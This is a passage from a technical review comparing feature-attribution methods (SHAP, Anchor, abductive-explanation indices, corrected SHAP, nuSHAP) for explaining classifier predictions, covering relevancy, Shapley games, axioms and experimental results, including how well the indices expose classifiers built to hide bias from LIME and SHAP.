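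SHAP and Anchor usually found many of the common features, but for more than 2,000 instances Anchor's explanation contained none of them. Those explanations may still consist of relevant features, since a relevant feature can occur in only a few AXps. SHAP took almost 100 seconds per instance on average and Anchor about 1.6 seconds. Both were much slower than computing an AXp, so speed is no reason to prefer the approximate tools for classifiers this simple.

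### Why XOR causes trouble

Formulas with XOR are harder for most of the tools. In the random formulas with ten variables, allowing NOT and XOR raised the divergence of five of the seven tools, including B-ReX. The other two, Saliency and Input × Gradient, improved, but Input × Gradient was still the worst tool on both kinds of formula. The pattern is less clear for single operations, since B-ReX was perfect on XOR and DeepLIFT did slightly better on XOR than on OR.

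*XAI-TRIS* (2023) reports a similar difficulty with images. Many popular methods did worse when no linear rule could separate the classes. When the object to recognise could appear in different places, some did worse than simple edge-detection filters that ignore the model. The study compares explanations with how the images were generated, not with relevancy, so it supports the general pattern but not any particular error rate.

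XOR is one of the easiest cases for exact SHAP scores. In an XOR of n features, the average output is 1/2 as long as at least one of those features is free, because half of the possible inputs then have output 1. The average moves to 0 or 1 only when the last feature is fixed. Each of the n features therefore has a score of 1/(2n) or −1/(2n), and any unused feature has a score of zero. These scores agree completely with relevancy, since all n features are necessary to every instance.

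The same property makes the scores hard to estimate. A tool that samples sets of features gets no information about the scores from any set that leaves a feature of the XOR free. A linear model fitted to the outputs for all combinations of the features, with equal weights, does no better. Its coefficients are all zero, because changing one feature raises the output as often as it lowers it. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues give a similar reason for the poor results of the two Shapley estimators.

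With AND and OR, a change in one feature can push the output in only one direction, so even a crude estimate tends to find the features that the formula uses. But exact SHAP scores for these formulas often give credit to irrelevant features, so even a perfect estimate of the scores can conflict with relevancy. On XOR, by contrast, a tool can do well only if its estimates are good.

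## Deciding what a disagreement shows

A conflict between an exact score and relevancy proves the score wrong only under two further premises: that the score should measure how much a feature mattered to the prediction being explained, and that an irrelevant feature did not matter to it. Marques-Silva and Huang accept both, and most objections are to one or the other.

### The case against the scores

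To support the first premise, Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, cites an early paper on Shapley explanations. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) said their method would assign a contribution of 0 to any feature that "has no influence on the prediction". They added that any effect a feature had on the output would show up in the contributions. Later papers describe the scores in similar terms. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and proposed its values as a unified measure of feature importance. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, write that a score indicates how relevant a feature value is "for this output label". Users who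 read the scores as importance for a particular prediction are therefore following the literature's own description.

The second premise rests on the fact that irrelevant features appear in no minimal rule for the output and no minimal adversarial example. Marques-Silva illustrates this with an OR of four features at (0,0,0,1). Setting x4 = 1 guarantees an output of 1, and changing x4 alone flips the output, so {4} is the only AXp and the only CXp. Marques-Silva calls the other three features "absolutely unimportant" because the output would stay at 1 whatever values they took. Yet their exact SHAP scores are −0.057 each, against 0.234 for feature 4.

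This argument can look circular because Létoffé and colleagues call scores misleading when they break the rule that a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant. Under that definition, one counterexample proves that SHAP scores can mislead, but not that they would mislead someone who wanted to know something else. Cases that people can judge without the definition give better support, such as the student whose honours status alone fixes the prediction but still scores 0.

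Létoffé and colleagues concede that the early examples might have come from a small number of possible cases, but the count over all four-feature functions answers this for Boolean classifiers. Huang and Marques-Silva expected the complaint that other definitions of the Shapley value exist, and they report that their initial experiments with baselines looked even worse. They also expected the complaint that counterexamples should come from practical, complex classifiers, and they point to conflicts in publicly available classifiers. Those classifiers are still small enough for exact computation, so nobody knows how often exact scores conflict with relevancy in large neural networks.

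Some defenders appeal to SHAP's record instead. A 2025 defence by He and Shaposhnik cites SHAP's contribution to discoveries in science and business and the more than 34,000 citations of the 2017 paper. Létoffé and colleagues quote this defence and answer that popularity can't establish rigour, and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions that depend on SHAP. They are right about the citations, but the need for reassessment depends on how a study used the scores. If it averaged them over thousands of cases to find out which features a model uses, conflicts with relevancy on single predictions do little to undermine its conclusions, because a feature can be irrelevant to one prediction and still useful to the classifier. Such conflicts are a much more serious problem for a study that used the scores to tell individual patients why they received a diagnosis.

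### What the null-player axiom promises

In Shapley's theory, a player is null if adding it to a set never changes the set's worth, and every null player is guaranteed a Shapley value of 0. Which players are null depends on how one measures the worth of a set.

For exact SHAP scores, the worth of a set of features is φ, the classifier's average output when those features are fixed at the instance's values. A feature is a null player only if fixing it never changes this average, which is a much stronger condition than irrelevancy. If all inputs are equally likely, a feature is a null player at an instance exactly when the classifier's output never depends on it.

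Holding a feature that the classifier never uses can't change any average, so such a feature is a null player. For the converse, suppose that feature i is a null player at the input v. For each setting of the other features, let d be the output with i at its value in v, minus the output with i at its other value. Adding i to a set S of held features changes φ by half the average of d over the settings that agree with v on S. Because i is a null player, all these averages are 0.

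1. Hold all the other features. Only one setting remains, so d is 0 there.
2. Free one of them. The average now covers two settings, and d is 0 in the one from step 1, so it is 0 in the other too.
3. Free more features, one extra at a time. Each new set of free features adds just one setting that earlier steps haven't covered, the one in which all of them differ from v. So d is 0 there as well.

Changing feature i therefore does not change the output at any instance. In Capdevielle and Cifuentes's terms, the null players are the features that are not useful.

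Irrelevant features are also null players, but of a different game, in which a set of held features has value 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. By the theorem about σ, a feature is irrelevant exactly when adding it to a set of held features never makes an insufficient set sufficient, which is the null-player condition for this game. At (1,0,1) in the three-feature classifier, feature 3 is a null player of this second game but not of the first, because holding it can raise the average output.

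SHAP scores therefore satisfy the axiom. Whether they also fulfil the promise made in 2010 depends on what "no influence on the prediction" means. They do if it means that the feature never affects the classifier's output, but not if it means that the feature plays no part in fixing or changing this particular output. Marques-Silva reads it the second way, which is natural for a method that explains individual predictions, but the axiom supports only the first reading.

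The axiom can't show that SHAP uses the right game, either. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) separate the value function, which gives each set of players its worth, from the rule that divides that worth among the players. Shapley's axioms govern only the division, and a good division "cannot correct a poorly chosen value function". They conclude that the axioms offer little justification for feature attribution.

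The critics take much the same view. In his 2026 talk, Marques-Silva says that Shapley's theory is sound and that the flaw is in the function used to explain classifiers. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, likewise argue for keeping Shapley values and changing the game. So when they call a score wrong, they mean it comes from the wrong game.

A relevant feature with a score of zero is harder to defend. These cases don't violate the axiom, which gives every null player a zero but doesn't rule out a zero for other players. But they conflict with Štrumbelj and Kononenko's other promise, that any effect on the output would show up in the contributions. At (1,1,1), feature 1 affects both the averages and the guarantee, but its score of zero reflects neither effect.

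### A departure from the average or a guarantee

SHAP scores add up to the output minus the average output, so they explain how the output departs from the average. In the OR of four features, the average is 15/16 and the output is 1. Learning that x1 is 0 lowers the expected output from 15/16 to 7/8, so feature 1 has a negative score. This score is correct information about the classifier, even though x4 = 1 guarantees an output of 1. Likewise, a rejected applicant with an excellent reference may want to know that the reference counted in their favour, although it is irrelevant to the rejection.

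Pliatsika generalizes this point in *We need to explain our explanations*. Defining a Shapley score requires choosing what to measure about the output, which population to compare with, and how to fill in the missing features. Each combination of choices defines a different game and therefore a different question, so two contradictory sets of scores for the same prediction can both be correct.

One of Pliatsika's examples is an invented survival show that picks contestants by muscle mass, height and gender. Anyone with muscle mass of 50 or less gets a "no", and anyone above 100 gets a "yes". Between these limits, men get a "maybe", while women get a "maybe" only if their height is above 50 (the units are arbitrary). A woman with muscle mass 91 and height 47 gets a "no", and her agent wants to know why she didn't get a "maybe".

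Pliatsika used 28,000 artificial cases to train and test a neural network, keeping 30% for testing, and then computed two sets of scores for this contestant. The first set used the usual SHAP settings, which compare the contestant with the whole training population. For the second, Pliatsika addressed the agent's question by counting only "maybe" as a success and comparing the contestant with people who had received a "maybe". Relevancy can also be computed for the agent's question if "no" and "yes" are treated as the same output. The last column shows the result for the show's rules.

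| Question | SHAP scores | Only AXp |
|---|---|---|
| Why "no"? | muscle mass highest, gender also high | muscle mass, height, gender |
| Why not "maybe"? | gender highest, muscle mass contributes nothing | height, gender |

Muscle mass is necessary to the "no", since with enough of it she would get a "yes". But changing muscle mass alone could not get her a "maybe", because her height and gender are enough to rule that out. The second set of scores agrees with relevancy for the second question, but someone who checked it against relevancy for the first would find a necessary feature with a score of zero and report an error.

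To confirm the second set of scores, Pliatsika argues from the rules that only gender and height can matter, because the contestant would have to be either a man or taller to get a "maybe". This is the reasoning behind contrastive explanations. Relevancy can therefore be a good check even for someone who thinks many Shapley games are legitimate, as long as they first decide which question they are asking.

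On Pliatsika's position, even if every score answers some question, a score can still be wrong because it may not answer the question the user asked. She therefore wants each explanation to come with a card stating the choices behind it. She considers two alternatives. Agreeing on one standard version would make scores easier to compare, but it would fix one question for everyone. Full knowledge of how the features cause each other would help fill in missing values, but it couldn't determine which comparison group a user cares about.

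Marques-Silva and Huang can reply that a list of feature importances beside a prediction suggests only one question, and that few users think of the expected output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* supports them without relying on relevancy. It argues that Shapley values have mathematical properties that may not match what people expect of an explanation, and that explanations based on these values generally fail to serve their purpose.

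The appeal to a different question can justify a non-zero score for an irrelevant feature, as with the applicant's reference, but it is much less convincing for the honours student. Someone who wants to know why the prediction of 1 is below the average of 17/12 would surely want to hear that honours status alone brings the average down to 1. Yet honours status scores 0, because its effects on the average cancel out over all orders of learning the features. Zero is the correct average change, but it is hard to think of a user who would ask for that average.

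### Where relevancy is the weaker guide

Relevancy has its own faults as a measure of importance. It is all or nothing, so one rare input can make a feature relevant. For example, a classifier with 20 features might return x1 for every input except the one where x1 is 1 and all the others are 0, for which it returns 0. When all 20 features are 1, the output is 1. Fixing x1 at 1 doesn't guarantee this output, but fixing x1 and any one other feature at 1 does. All 20 features are therefore relevant, 19 of them because of a single input out of 1,048,576. Those 19 have exact SHAP scores of about 0.00000005 each, compared with about 0.5 for x1.

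For most purposes, the SHAP scores describe this classifier better. But a tester who rounded them would report 19 relevant features with a score of zero. The best defence of relevancy is that someone who needs certainty, for instance because the output controls a safety system, can't ignore the exception. The degree of responsibility also helps, since it gives feature 1 the value 1 and each of the others only 1/19.

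A second problem is that the usual definition counts impossible inputs. Cooper and Amgoud point out that AXps implicitly assume that features are independent, although almost all real applications constrain which values can occur together. An AXp may therefore include a feature only because it rules out an impossible input, such as a pregnant man. This is no reason to prefer SHAP scores that average over all combinations of values, because those averages include the same impossible inputs.

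Leaving the impossible inputs out of both calculations can create a different problem, in which relevancy and Shapley scores both credit a feature that the classifier ignores. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, the classifier is NOT x1 and the instance is (0,0), and excluding the input (1,0) makes feature 2 relevant. If the three remaining inputs are equally likely, the average output is 2/3 when neither feature is held fixed and 1 when either or both are. Each feature then has a Shapley score of 1/6, so the scores agree perfectly with relevancy.

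Il Idrissi and colleagues describe a similar effect for importance over a whole dataset. Their model adds X1 and X2 and ignores X3, which has a correlation of ρ with X1. When Shapley values divide up the output's variance, X3 receives a share of ρ²/4, or 16% when ρ is 0.8. So when features depend on each other, agreement with relevancy doesn't prove that a score describes the classifier correctly.

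In large models, nearly every feature may be relevant. If all of them are, relevancy can detect only one kind of error, a relevant feature with a score of zero, because the other kinds involve an irrelevant feature. In experiments by Huang, Cooper and colleagues, most of the features checked in large circuits were relevant, but only about a third were in one of the monotonic neural networks. A tester should therefore report how many features were irrelevant, because a method can very easily avoid errors on a model without irrelevant features.

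### Reading a mismatch

The first thing to establish is what the user wanted to know, since this determines whether relevancy is the right standard at all.

| What the user wants to know | What a non-zero score for an irrelevant feature means |
|---|---|
| What guarantees this output, or what would change it? | The score is wrong for this purpose |
| Which values raised or lowered the expected output? | It may be correct |
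| Why this output and not one particular alternative? | Check relevancy again for that alternative |
| Which features does the classifier use at all? | It is correct if the feature is useful |

If the user's question does call for relevancy, the next step is to rule out estimation error. For a small classifier, one can compute the exact score. Otherwise, one can run the tool several times with different random samples. Pliatsika did this with an example from SHAP's own documentation, in which SHAP compares each image with 100 others to explain how a network recognises handwritten digits. She changed only the random choice of those 100 images, and the pixels marked as important changed noticeably. A conflict that appears in only some runs is weak evidence about the definition of the score. One that appears in every run may still come from a bias in the tool, so repeated runs can't replace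 an exact calculation.

A conflict in the exact scores may still depend on unrealistic inputs. This can be tested by removing the impossible inputs and recomputing both relevancy and the scores. At (1,0,1) in the three-feature classifier, the irrelevant feature 3 scores 1/8. If x3 can be 1 only when x1 is 1, six inputs remain. On these, x2 = 0 is enough to guarantee the output 0, so {2} is the only AXp and feature 1 becomes irrelevant as well. If the six inputs are equally likely, the scores of features 1, 2 and 3 are 1/18, −4/9 and 1/18. Feature 3 is still irrelevant with a nonzero score, though that score is less than half its former size, and the same conflict now arises for feature 1.

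The scores, unlike relevance and responsibility, also depend on how likely each input is. Cifuentes and colleagues consider a classifier that accepts an input if at most one of its three features, x, y and z, is 1. At (0,0,0), fixing any two features guarantees acceptance, so all three are relevant and have equal responsibility. If x and y are 1 half the time and z is 1 three quarters of the time, z has the highest score, 0.25 against 0.19 for the others. If z is 1 only a quarter of the time, it has the lowest, 0.08 against 0.15.

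Because the true probabilities are usually unknown, Cifuentes and colleagues propose giving each one a range and calculating the highest and lowest scores a feature can have. For independent Boolean features, both extremes occur when each probability is at one end of its range, so there are finitely many cases to check, but the number doubles with each feature. In their experiments on a real dataset, most rankings depended on the choice of probabilities, even among the top three features. They also use "irrelevancy" to mean a score of zero, so their results on irrelevancy don't concern features absent from every AXp.

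The same method shows which conflicts in the three-feature classifier are robust. Let the features be independent, with probabilities p1, p2 and p3 of being 1.

| Instance | Feature | Score | Conflict with relevancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,1) | 3, irrelevant | (1 − p1) × (1 − p3) / 2 | unless p1 or p3 is 1 |
| (1,1,1) | 1, relevant | (1 − p1) × (p2 − p3) / 2 | only if p1 is 1 or p2 equals p3 |

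If all three probabilities lie between 0.4 and 0.6, feature 3's score at (1,0,1) lies between 0.08 and 0.18, so this conflict doesn't depend on their exact values. But feature 1's score at (1,1,1) changes from zero to 0.025 if p2 rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the others stay at 0.5, and the strict test then finds no error. Feature 1 still ranks last, so a user who looks only at the top scores would still miss it. A tester therefore shouldn't treat the disappearance of an exact zero as proof that the problem has gone.

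The last check is whether the conflict changes the ranking. At (1,0,1), the score of the relevant feature 1 is −(1 − p1) × (1 + p3 − p2) / 2. The irrelevant feature 3 has a larger absolute score exactly when p2 is more than twice p3, provided that p1 is below 1. This can't happen with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, so the only effect of the conflict is an unnecessary feature at the bottom of the list. But if x2 is 1 in 80% of cases and x3 in 30%, feature 3 moves above feature 1, and a user who examines only the top two features would look at an irrelevant one and miss a necessary one.

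## Choosing a score that respects relevancy

A score avoids conflicts with relevancy if it is zero for exactly the irrelevant features. To define such a score, some researchers count how often a feature appears in AXps, while others keep the Shapley value but change the value assigned to each set of features.

### Counting abductive explanations

Formal feature attribution, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives each feature the share of AXps that contain it:

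FFA(i) = (number of AXps that contain i) / (number of AXps)

An irrelevant feature is in no AXp and scores 0, while a necessary feature scores 1. In the three-feature classifier, the AXps at (1,1,1) are {1,2} and {2,3}, so features 1, 2 and 3 score 1/2, 1 and 1/2. At (1,0,1) the only AXp is {1,2}, so they score 1, 1 and 0.

Cuartas Granada and colleagues use the same score for finite automata and call it unbiased. For the automaton that rejects "accc", where the AXps are {1,2} and {1,4}, the four letters score 1, 1/2, 0 and 1/2. The term "unbiased" is fair in that the score uses every AXp rather than whichever one a search finds first, but weighting them equally is still a choice.

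In *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2024), Biradar, Izza and colleagues show why the weights matter. A lender approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants the money for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. One applicant meets all these conditions, so the AXps are {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. Someone who sees only the first of these can't tell whether the credit score mattered. Biradar and colleagues argue that it mattered more than age, because it guarantees the loan by itself. They study three ways to combine AXps into scores:

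- The Holler-Packel index is the number of AXps that contain the feature.
- The Deegan-Packel index gives each AXp one point, which its features share equally. A feature's score is the sum of its portions.
- The responsibility index is 1 divided by the size of the smallest AXp that contains the feature, or 0 if there is none.

The names of the first two indices come from the study of voting power. The Holler-Packel index ranks the features of a prediction in the same order as the AXp share, because the share is that index divided by the total number of AXps. For the loan, it gives all four features a score of 1, so it does not show the difference between age and credit score that motivated the work. The other two indices give 1/2 to age and purpose and 1 to credit score and bank balance.

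The responsibility index is easy to confuse with the degree of responsibility, which depends on the smallest CXp instead. At (1,1,1), feature 2 has a responsibility index of 1/2 but a degree of responsibility of 1.

### What the axioms settle

Biradar and colleagues justify each index by a list of properties that no other score based on AXps satisfies in full. All three indices share two of these properties. Symmetry means that renumbering the features doesn't change their scores, and the null-feature property means that a feature in no AXp scores 0.

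The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices also satisfy minimal monotonicity. If a feature gains AXps and loses none, its score can't fall, and if its AXps stay the same, so does its score. The two indices differ only in the required total of their scores, which is the combined size of all the AXps for Holler-Packel and the number of AXps for Deegan-Packel. It is hard to see why a user would prefer one total to the other.

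The responsibility index needs different properties. A feature must not score lower than another whose smallest AXp is larger, and a feature whose only AXp contains just that feature must score 1. When several relevant features are merged into one, such as a street and a house number into an address, the merged feature must not score more than its parts did together.

One might also want the scores to add up to 1, so that each is a share of the credit. Biradar and colleagues prove that no score can combine this with symmetry, the null-feature property and minimal monotonicity. Two classifiers with two features each are enough to show why. The instance is (1,1) for both.

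1. If the classifier returns x1, the only AXp is {1}. Feature 2 scores 0, so feature 1 must score 1.
2. If the classifier is x1 OR x2, the AXps are {1} and {2}. Feature 1 is in the same AXp as before, so it must still score 1. By symmetry feature 2 scores 1 as well, and the total is 2.

A designer therefore has to choose between a fixed total and a score that other reasons for the same output can't reduce.

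### Changing the game

The critics of SHAP blame its value function rather than Shapley's theory. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, replace that function with one that makes a set of features worth 1 if it is sufficient and 0 otherwise. This is the function σ, so the corrected SHAP score is

C(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ σ(S ∪ {i}) − σ(S) ], summing over all sets S ⊆ F that leave out i

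The proof that C(i) is zero exactly when feature i is irrelevant takes three steps:

1. Adding a feature to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so σ(S ∪ {i}) − σ(S) is always 0 or 1.
2. All the weights are positive and no term is negative, so the terms can't cancel. C(i) is zero exactly when every difference is 0.
3. Every difference is 0 exactly when σ doesn't depend on whether feature i is held. By the theorem about σ, this is the case exactly when i is irrelevant.

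For any classifier that isn't constant, the corrected scores add up to 1, because the full set of features is sufficient and the empty set is not. Suppose we fix the features at their values in the instance, one at a time and in random order. Then C(i) is the probability that fixing feature i is the step that first guarantees the output.

The three features can be ordered in six ways. At (1,1,1), feature 1 completes the guarantee only in the order 2, 1, 3, and feature 3 only in the order 2, 3, 1. Feature 2 completes it in the other four, so the scores are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. At (1,0,1), whichever of features 1 and 2 comes later completes the guarantee, so the scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

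Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same calculation in 1954 to measure voting power, giving a coalition a value of 1 if it can pass a motion. Because the scores must add up to a fixed total, the corrected score can't satisfy minimal monotonicity. For example, feature 1 scores 1 when the classifier returns x1 but only 1/2 when it returns x1 OR x2. The AXp share falls in the same way.

Létoffé and colleagues also consider a game in which a set is worth 1 if changing its features can flip the output. This game gives the same scores. Feature i completes a guarantee by joining S exactly when it makes a flip possible by joining the set of features that are neither i nor in S. These two sets have |S| and m − |S| − 1 features, so they have the same weight. However, a feature's share of the AXps can differ from its share of the CXps. At (1,1,1), feature 2 is in all the AXps, but the CXps are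 {2} and {1,3}, so every feature is in half of them. Someone who uses shares therefore has to decide which kind of explanation to count.

The corrected score depends only on which inputs have the same output as the instance, so it also works for categorical outputs and doesn't change when the other outputs are recoded. For the honours student, whose exact SHAP scores depended on other students' predictions, the corrected score is 1 for honours and 0 for the other two features.

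Changing the game used to compute Shapley values does not always make them respect relevancy. In an example from Létoffé and colleagues, the output is 1 if x1 is 1 and twice x2 otherwise. At (1,1) only feature 1 is relevant, but with a baseline of (0,0) its Shapley value is 0 and feature 2's is 1.

They also test a compromise that takes less computation. It keeps the averages but replaces each output with 1 if it matches the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. Across 112 instances from six small decision trees with more than two outputs, the ordinary SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 instances, and the modified tool in none. But for true/false classifiers, the change only reverses the signs of the scores when the output is 0. In the four-feature tree at (0,0,0,0), for example, the irrelevant feature would still rank first.

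### The same zeros, different sizes

The table compares the scores on the two instances of the three-feature classifier, with features 1, 2 and 3 in order.

| Score | (1,1,1) | (1,0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AXps | 1/2, 1, 1/2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Holler-Packel | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1/2, 1, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Responsibility index | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Corrected SHAP | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
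| Exact SHAP | 0, 3/8, 1/8 | −1/4, −3/8, 1/8 |

All the scores except the last give zero to the same features. Their nonzero values differ, and with more features they can also rank different features first. An example is x1 OR (x2 AND (x3 OR x4)) at (1,1,1,1), where the AXps are {1}, {2,3} and {2,4}.

| Score | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AXps | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
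| Deegan-Packel | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Responsibility index | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Corrected SHAP | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

Feature 1 guarantees the output by itself, whereas feature 2 appears in more explanations. The AXp share ranks feature 2 first, the responsibility index and the corrected score rank feature 1 first, and the Deegan-Packel index ranks the two equally. Relevancy can't show which ranking is better, because all four features are relevant.

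There are other reasons to prefer the corrected score here. Suppose that eight features, instead of two, could each guarantee the output together with feature 2. There would then be nine AXps, and feature 1's share would fall to 1/9, although it still guarantees the output alone. Its corrected score would stay just above 1/2. The corrected score also separates the loan applicant's features as Biradar and colleagues wanted, with 5/12 each for credit score and bank balance and 1/12 each for age and purpose.

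But the corrected score, like relevancy and the AXp counts, is sensitive to rare inputs. For example, suppose a classifier with 20 features returns x1 for every input except one, returning 0 when x2 is 0 and all the other features are 1. When all 20 features are 1, the only AXp is {1,2}, so features 1 and 2 each have a corrected score of 1/2, although their exact SHAP scores are about 0.50 and 0.05.

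### Estimating the corrected score

Computing any of these scores exactly is at least as hard as deciding relevancy, so it is NP-hard for d-DNNF circuits. The corrected score is easy to compute from a truth table, but Létoffé and colleagues still describe efficient exact computation as an open problem in their 2026 overview. Computing the AXp counts requires the complete list of AXps, which had over a million entries in the earlier example with 20 pairs of features.

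Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore built nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the corrected score. It uses a sampling method that Castro, Gómez and Tejada published in 2009:

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Hold them at their values in the instance, one after another, and check after each step whether the held features are sufficient.
3. Give one point to the feature that completes the guarantee.
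4. Repeat with many random orders, and divide each feature's points by the number of orders.

An irrelevant feature never completes a guarantee, so its estimate is exactly 0 however few orders the tool tries, whereas its ordinary SHAP estimate may not be. But a relevant feature that rarely completes the guarantee may also get an estimate of 0.

The user chooses a margin of error and the probability of exceeding it. Marques-Silva and colleagues set these to 0.0015 and 0.015, which takes about 657,000 orders in the worst case by the usual normal approximation. The margin is still wide for images. The scores add up to 1, so with 784 pixels the average score is 0.0013, less than the margin. Actual errors for such small scores should be far smaller, but the guarantee alone doesn't ensure that the pixels are ranked correctly.

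Each order requires several sufficiency checks. If the model allows quick checks, as a decision tree does, nuSHAP can use the model itself. Otherwise it checks sufficiency on a sample, such as the training data or altered inputs drawn by another tool. For each sampled input with a different output, it looks for a held feature whose value differs from the instance's.

Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting explanations are "data-accurate, but not model-accurate". They also write that nuSHAP is guaranteed not to mislead, but the guarantee applies only to the sample. Two of Cooper and Amgoud's examples show how far it can be from the model:

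| Classifier and instance | Corrected scores over all inputs | Corrected scores on the sample |
|---|---|---|
| (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4) at (1,1,1,1), with the six-input sample | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2/3, 0, 1/6, 1/6 |
| NOT x1 at (0,0), with every input except (1,0) | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |

In the first row, a relevant feature gets zero. In the second, half the credit goes to a feature the classifier never uses. The corrected score was meant to prevent these errors, and trying more random orders can't remove them.

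### nuSHAP and the SHAP tool

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the rankings produced by nuSHAP and the SHAP tool on 11 datasets. They used 50 instances from each dataset, except for the handwritten digits of MNIST, where they used 20. nuSHAP used the inputs that SHAP had sampled. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, where a perfect match scores 0.97 in this comparison, or 0.94 for iris, which has only four features.

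The table shows the mean overlap when SHAP's features are ranked by signed score and by absolute score. The chance column gives the average overlap for a random order, which is about 1.78/m with m features, or 1.63/4 for iris.

| Dataset | Model | Features | Signed | Absolute | Chance | SHAP time | nuSHAP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.0 s | 1.5 s |
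| mux6 | decision tree | 6 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.0 s | 1.5 s |
| corral | logistic regression | 6 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.1 s | 1.5 s |
| spambase | nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.5 s | 2.7 s |
| adult | logistic regression | 14 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 3.4 s | 1.9 s |
| connect_4 | nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 21.7 s | 4.5 s |
| spectf | nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.7 s | 2.9 s |
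| dna | boosted trees | 180 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 23.0 s | 4.5 s |
| clean1 | boosted trees | 166 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 6.8 s | 2.7 s |
| coil2000 | boosted trees | 85 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 28.2 s | 1.7 s |
| MNIST | neural network | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.002 | 281.3 s | 48.9 s |

Both the original paper and the 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the two tools are essentially uncorrelated. This is true of MNIST, where no image had an overlap above 0.06, and nearly true of coil2000, but not of the other datasets. On iris the mean overlap is 0.84 out of a possible 0.94, and on spambase it is more than ten times what chance would give. Marques-Silva and colleagues also find it surprising that the overlap never reaches 1 on corral or mux6, but with these settings a perfect match scores 0.97, and the overlap reaches that value on both datasets.

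Agreement is still poor on most of the larger datasets, but a low overlap doesn't show that SHAP assigns importance to irrelevant features. For x1 OR (x2 AND (x3 OR x4)), the AXp share and the corrected score both respect relevancy but put different features first, so their overlap can't exceed 1/2. Ties may also lower the figures, because nuSHAP gives every irrelevant feature a score of zero, and the paper doesn't explain how it orders tied features. Counting the irrelevant features ranked above relevant ones would have been a more direct test.

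Corral and mux6 come closest to a fair test of the definitions. Their samples contained almost all of the 64 possible inputs, so sufficiency on the sample was nearly the same as sufficiency for the model. SHAP also ran in its exact mode on both, which leaves little room for estimation error. The overlaps of 0.53 and 0.70 must therefore come mainly from the different definitions and the handling of ties. On MNIST, SHAP estimated its scores, and nuSHAP had about 2,930 sampled images for 784 pixels. In such a sample, a few pixels with unusual shades may be enough to rule out every other digit. An overlap of zero therefore doesn't show which tool was further from the model.

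nuSHAP was faster on six of the 11 datasets, including the most expensive one, and never took more than about 2.2 seconds longer than SHAP on the others. Its times may leave out the cost of drawing the samples, since it received these from SHAP. In a talk in July 2026, Marques-Silva still described nuSHAP as a prototype.

### LIME and SHAP against combined explanations

Biradar and colleagues compared their three indices with LIME and SHAP on classifiers built to deceive those two tools. Slack and colleagues devised the deception in 2020. It works because LIME and SHAP run the model on altered inputs that often look unlike real data. The classifier checks whether an input looks real. If it does, the classifier bases its prediction only on a sensitive feature, such as race. If not, it uses one or two harmless features, which act as decoys.

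The tests used COMPAS, which has records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, and German Credit, which covers 1,000 loan applicants. For each person, Biradar and colleagues listed all the AXps and computed the indices. The table shows how often each method ranked the sensitive feature first, with ties allowed. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices gave the same results.

| Dataset and target of the attack | Sensitive feature | Tool under attack | Responsibility index | Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel |
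|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, LIME | race | 0% | 92% | 85% |
| COMPAS, SHAP | race | 42% | 95% | 87% |
| German Credit, LIME | gender | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit, SHAP | gender | 0% | 93% | 87% |

The indices were far better at exposing the bias. The responsibility index had the highest figures partly because it produces many ties. In the attack on LIME with COMPAS data, it also ranked each of the two decoys first for 60% of the defendants, while the other two indices did so for 16%. An auditor who saw race tied with two harmless features might not suspect that the model is biased, so the other two indices' lower figures of 85% and 87% may reflect more useful rankings.

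In these results, LIME and SHAP ranked the decoys above the feature that decided almost every real case. Giving the decoys nonzero scores was not an error, because they appear in AXps for many of the defendants. An AXp's guarantee has to cover all inputs, including unrealistic ones where the decoys determine the output. The attacks also target LIME and SHAP specifically, so the gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary classifier.

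None of these experiments involved people using the scores. Biradar and colleagues leave an empirical comparison of their three indices to future work. A score defined to be zero for the right features may still be hard to interpret. The loan applicant's scores of 5/12 for bank balance and 1/12 for age are correct, but the applicant may learn more from the three AXps: the credit score was enough, the bank balance was enough, and age and purpose together were enough.
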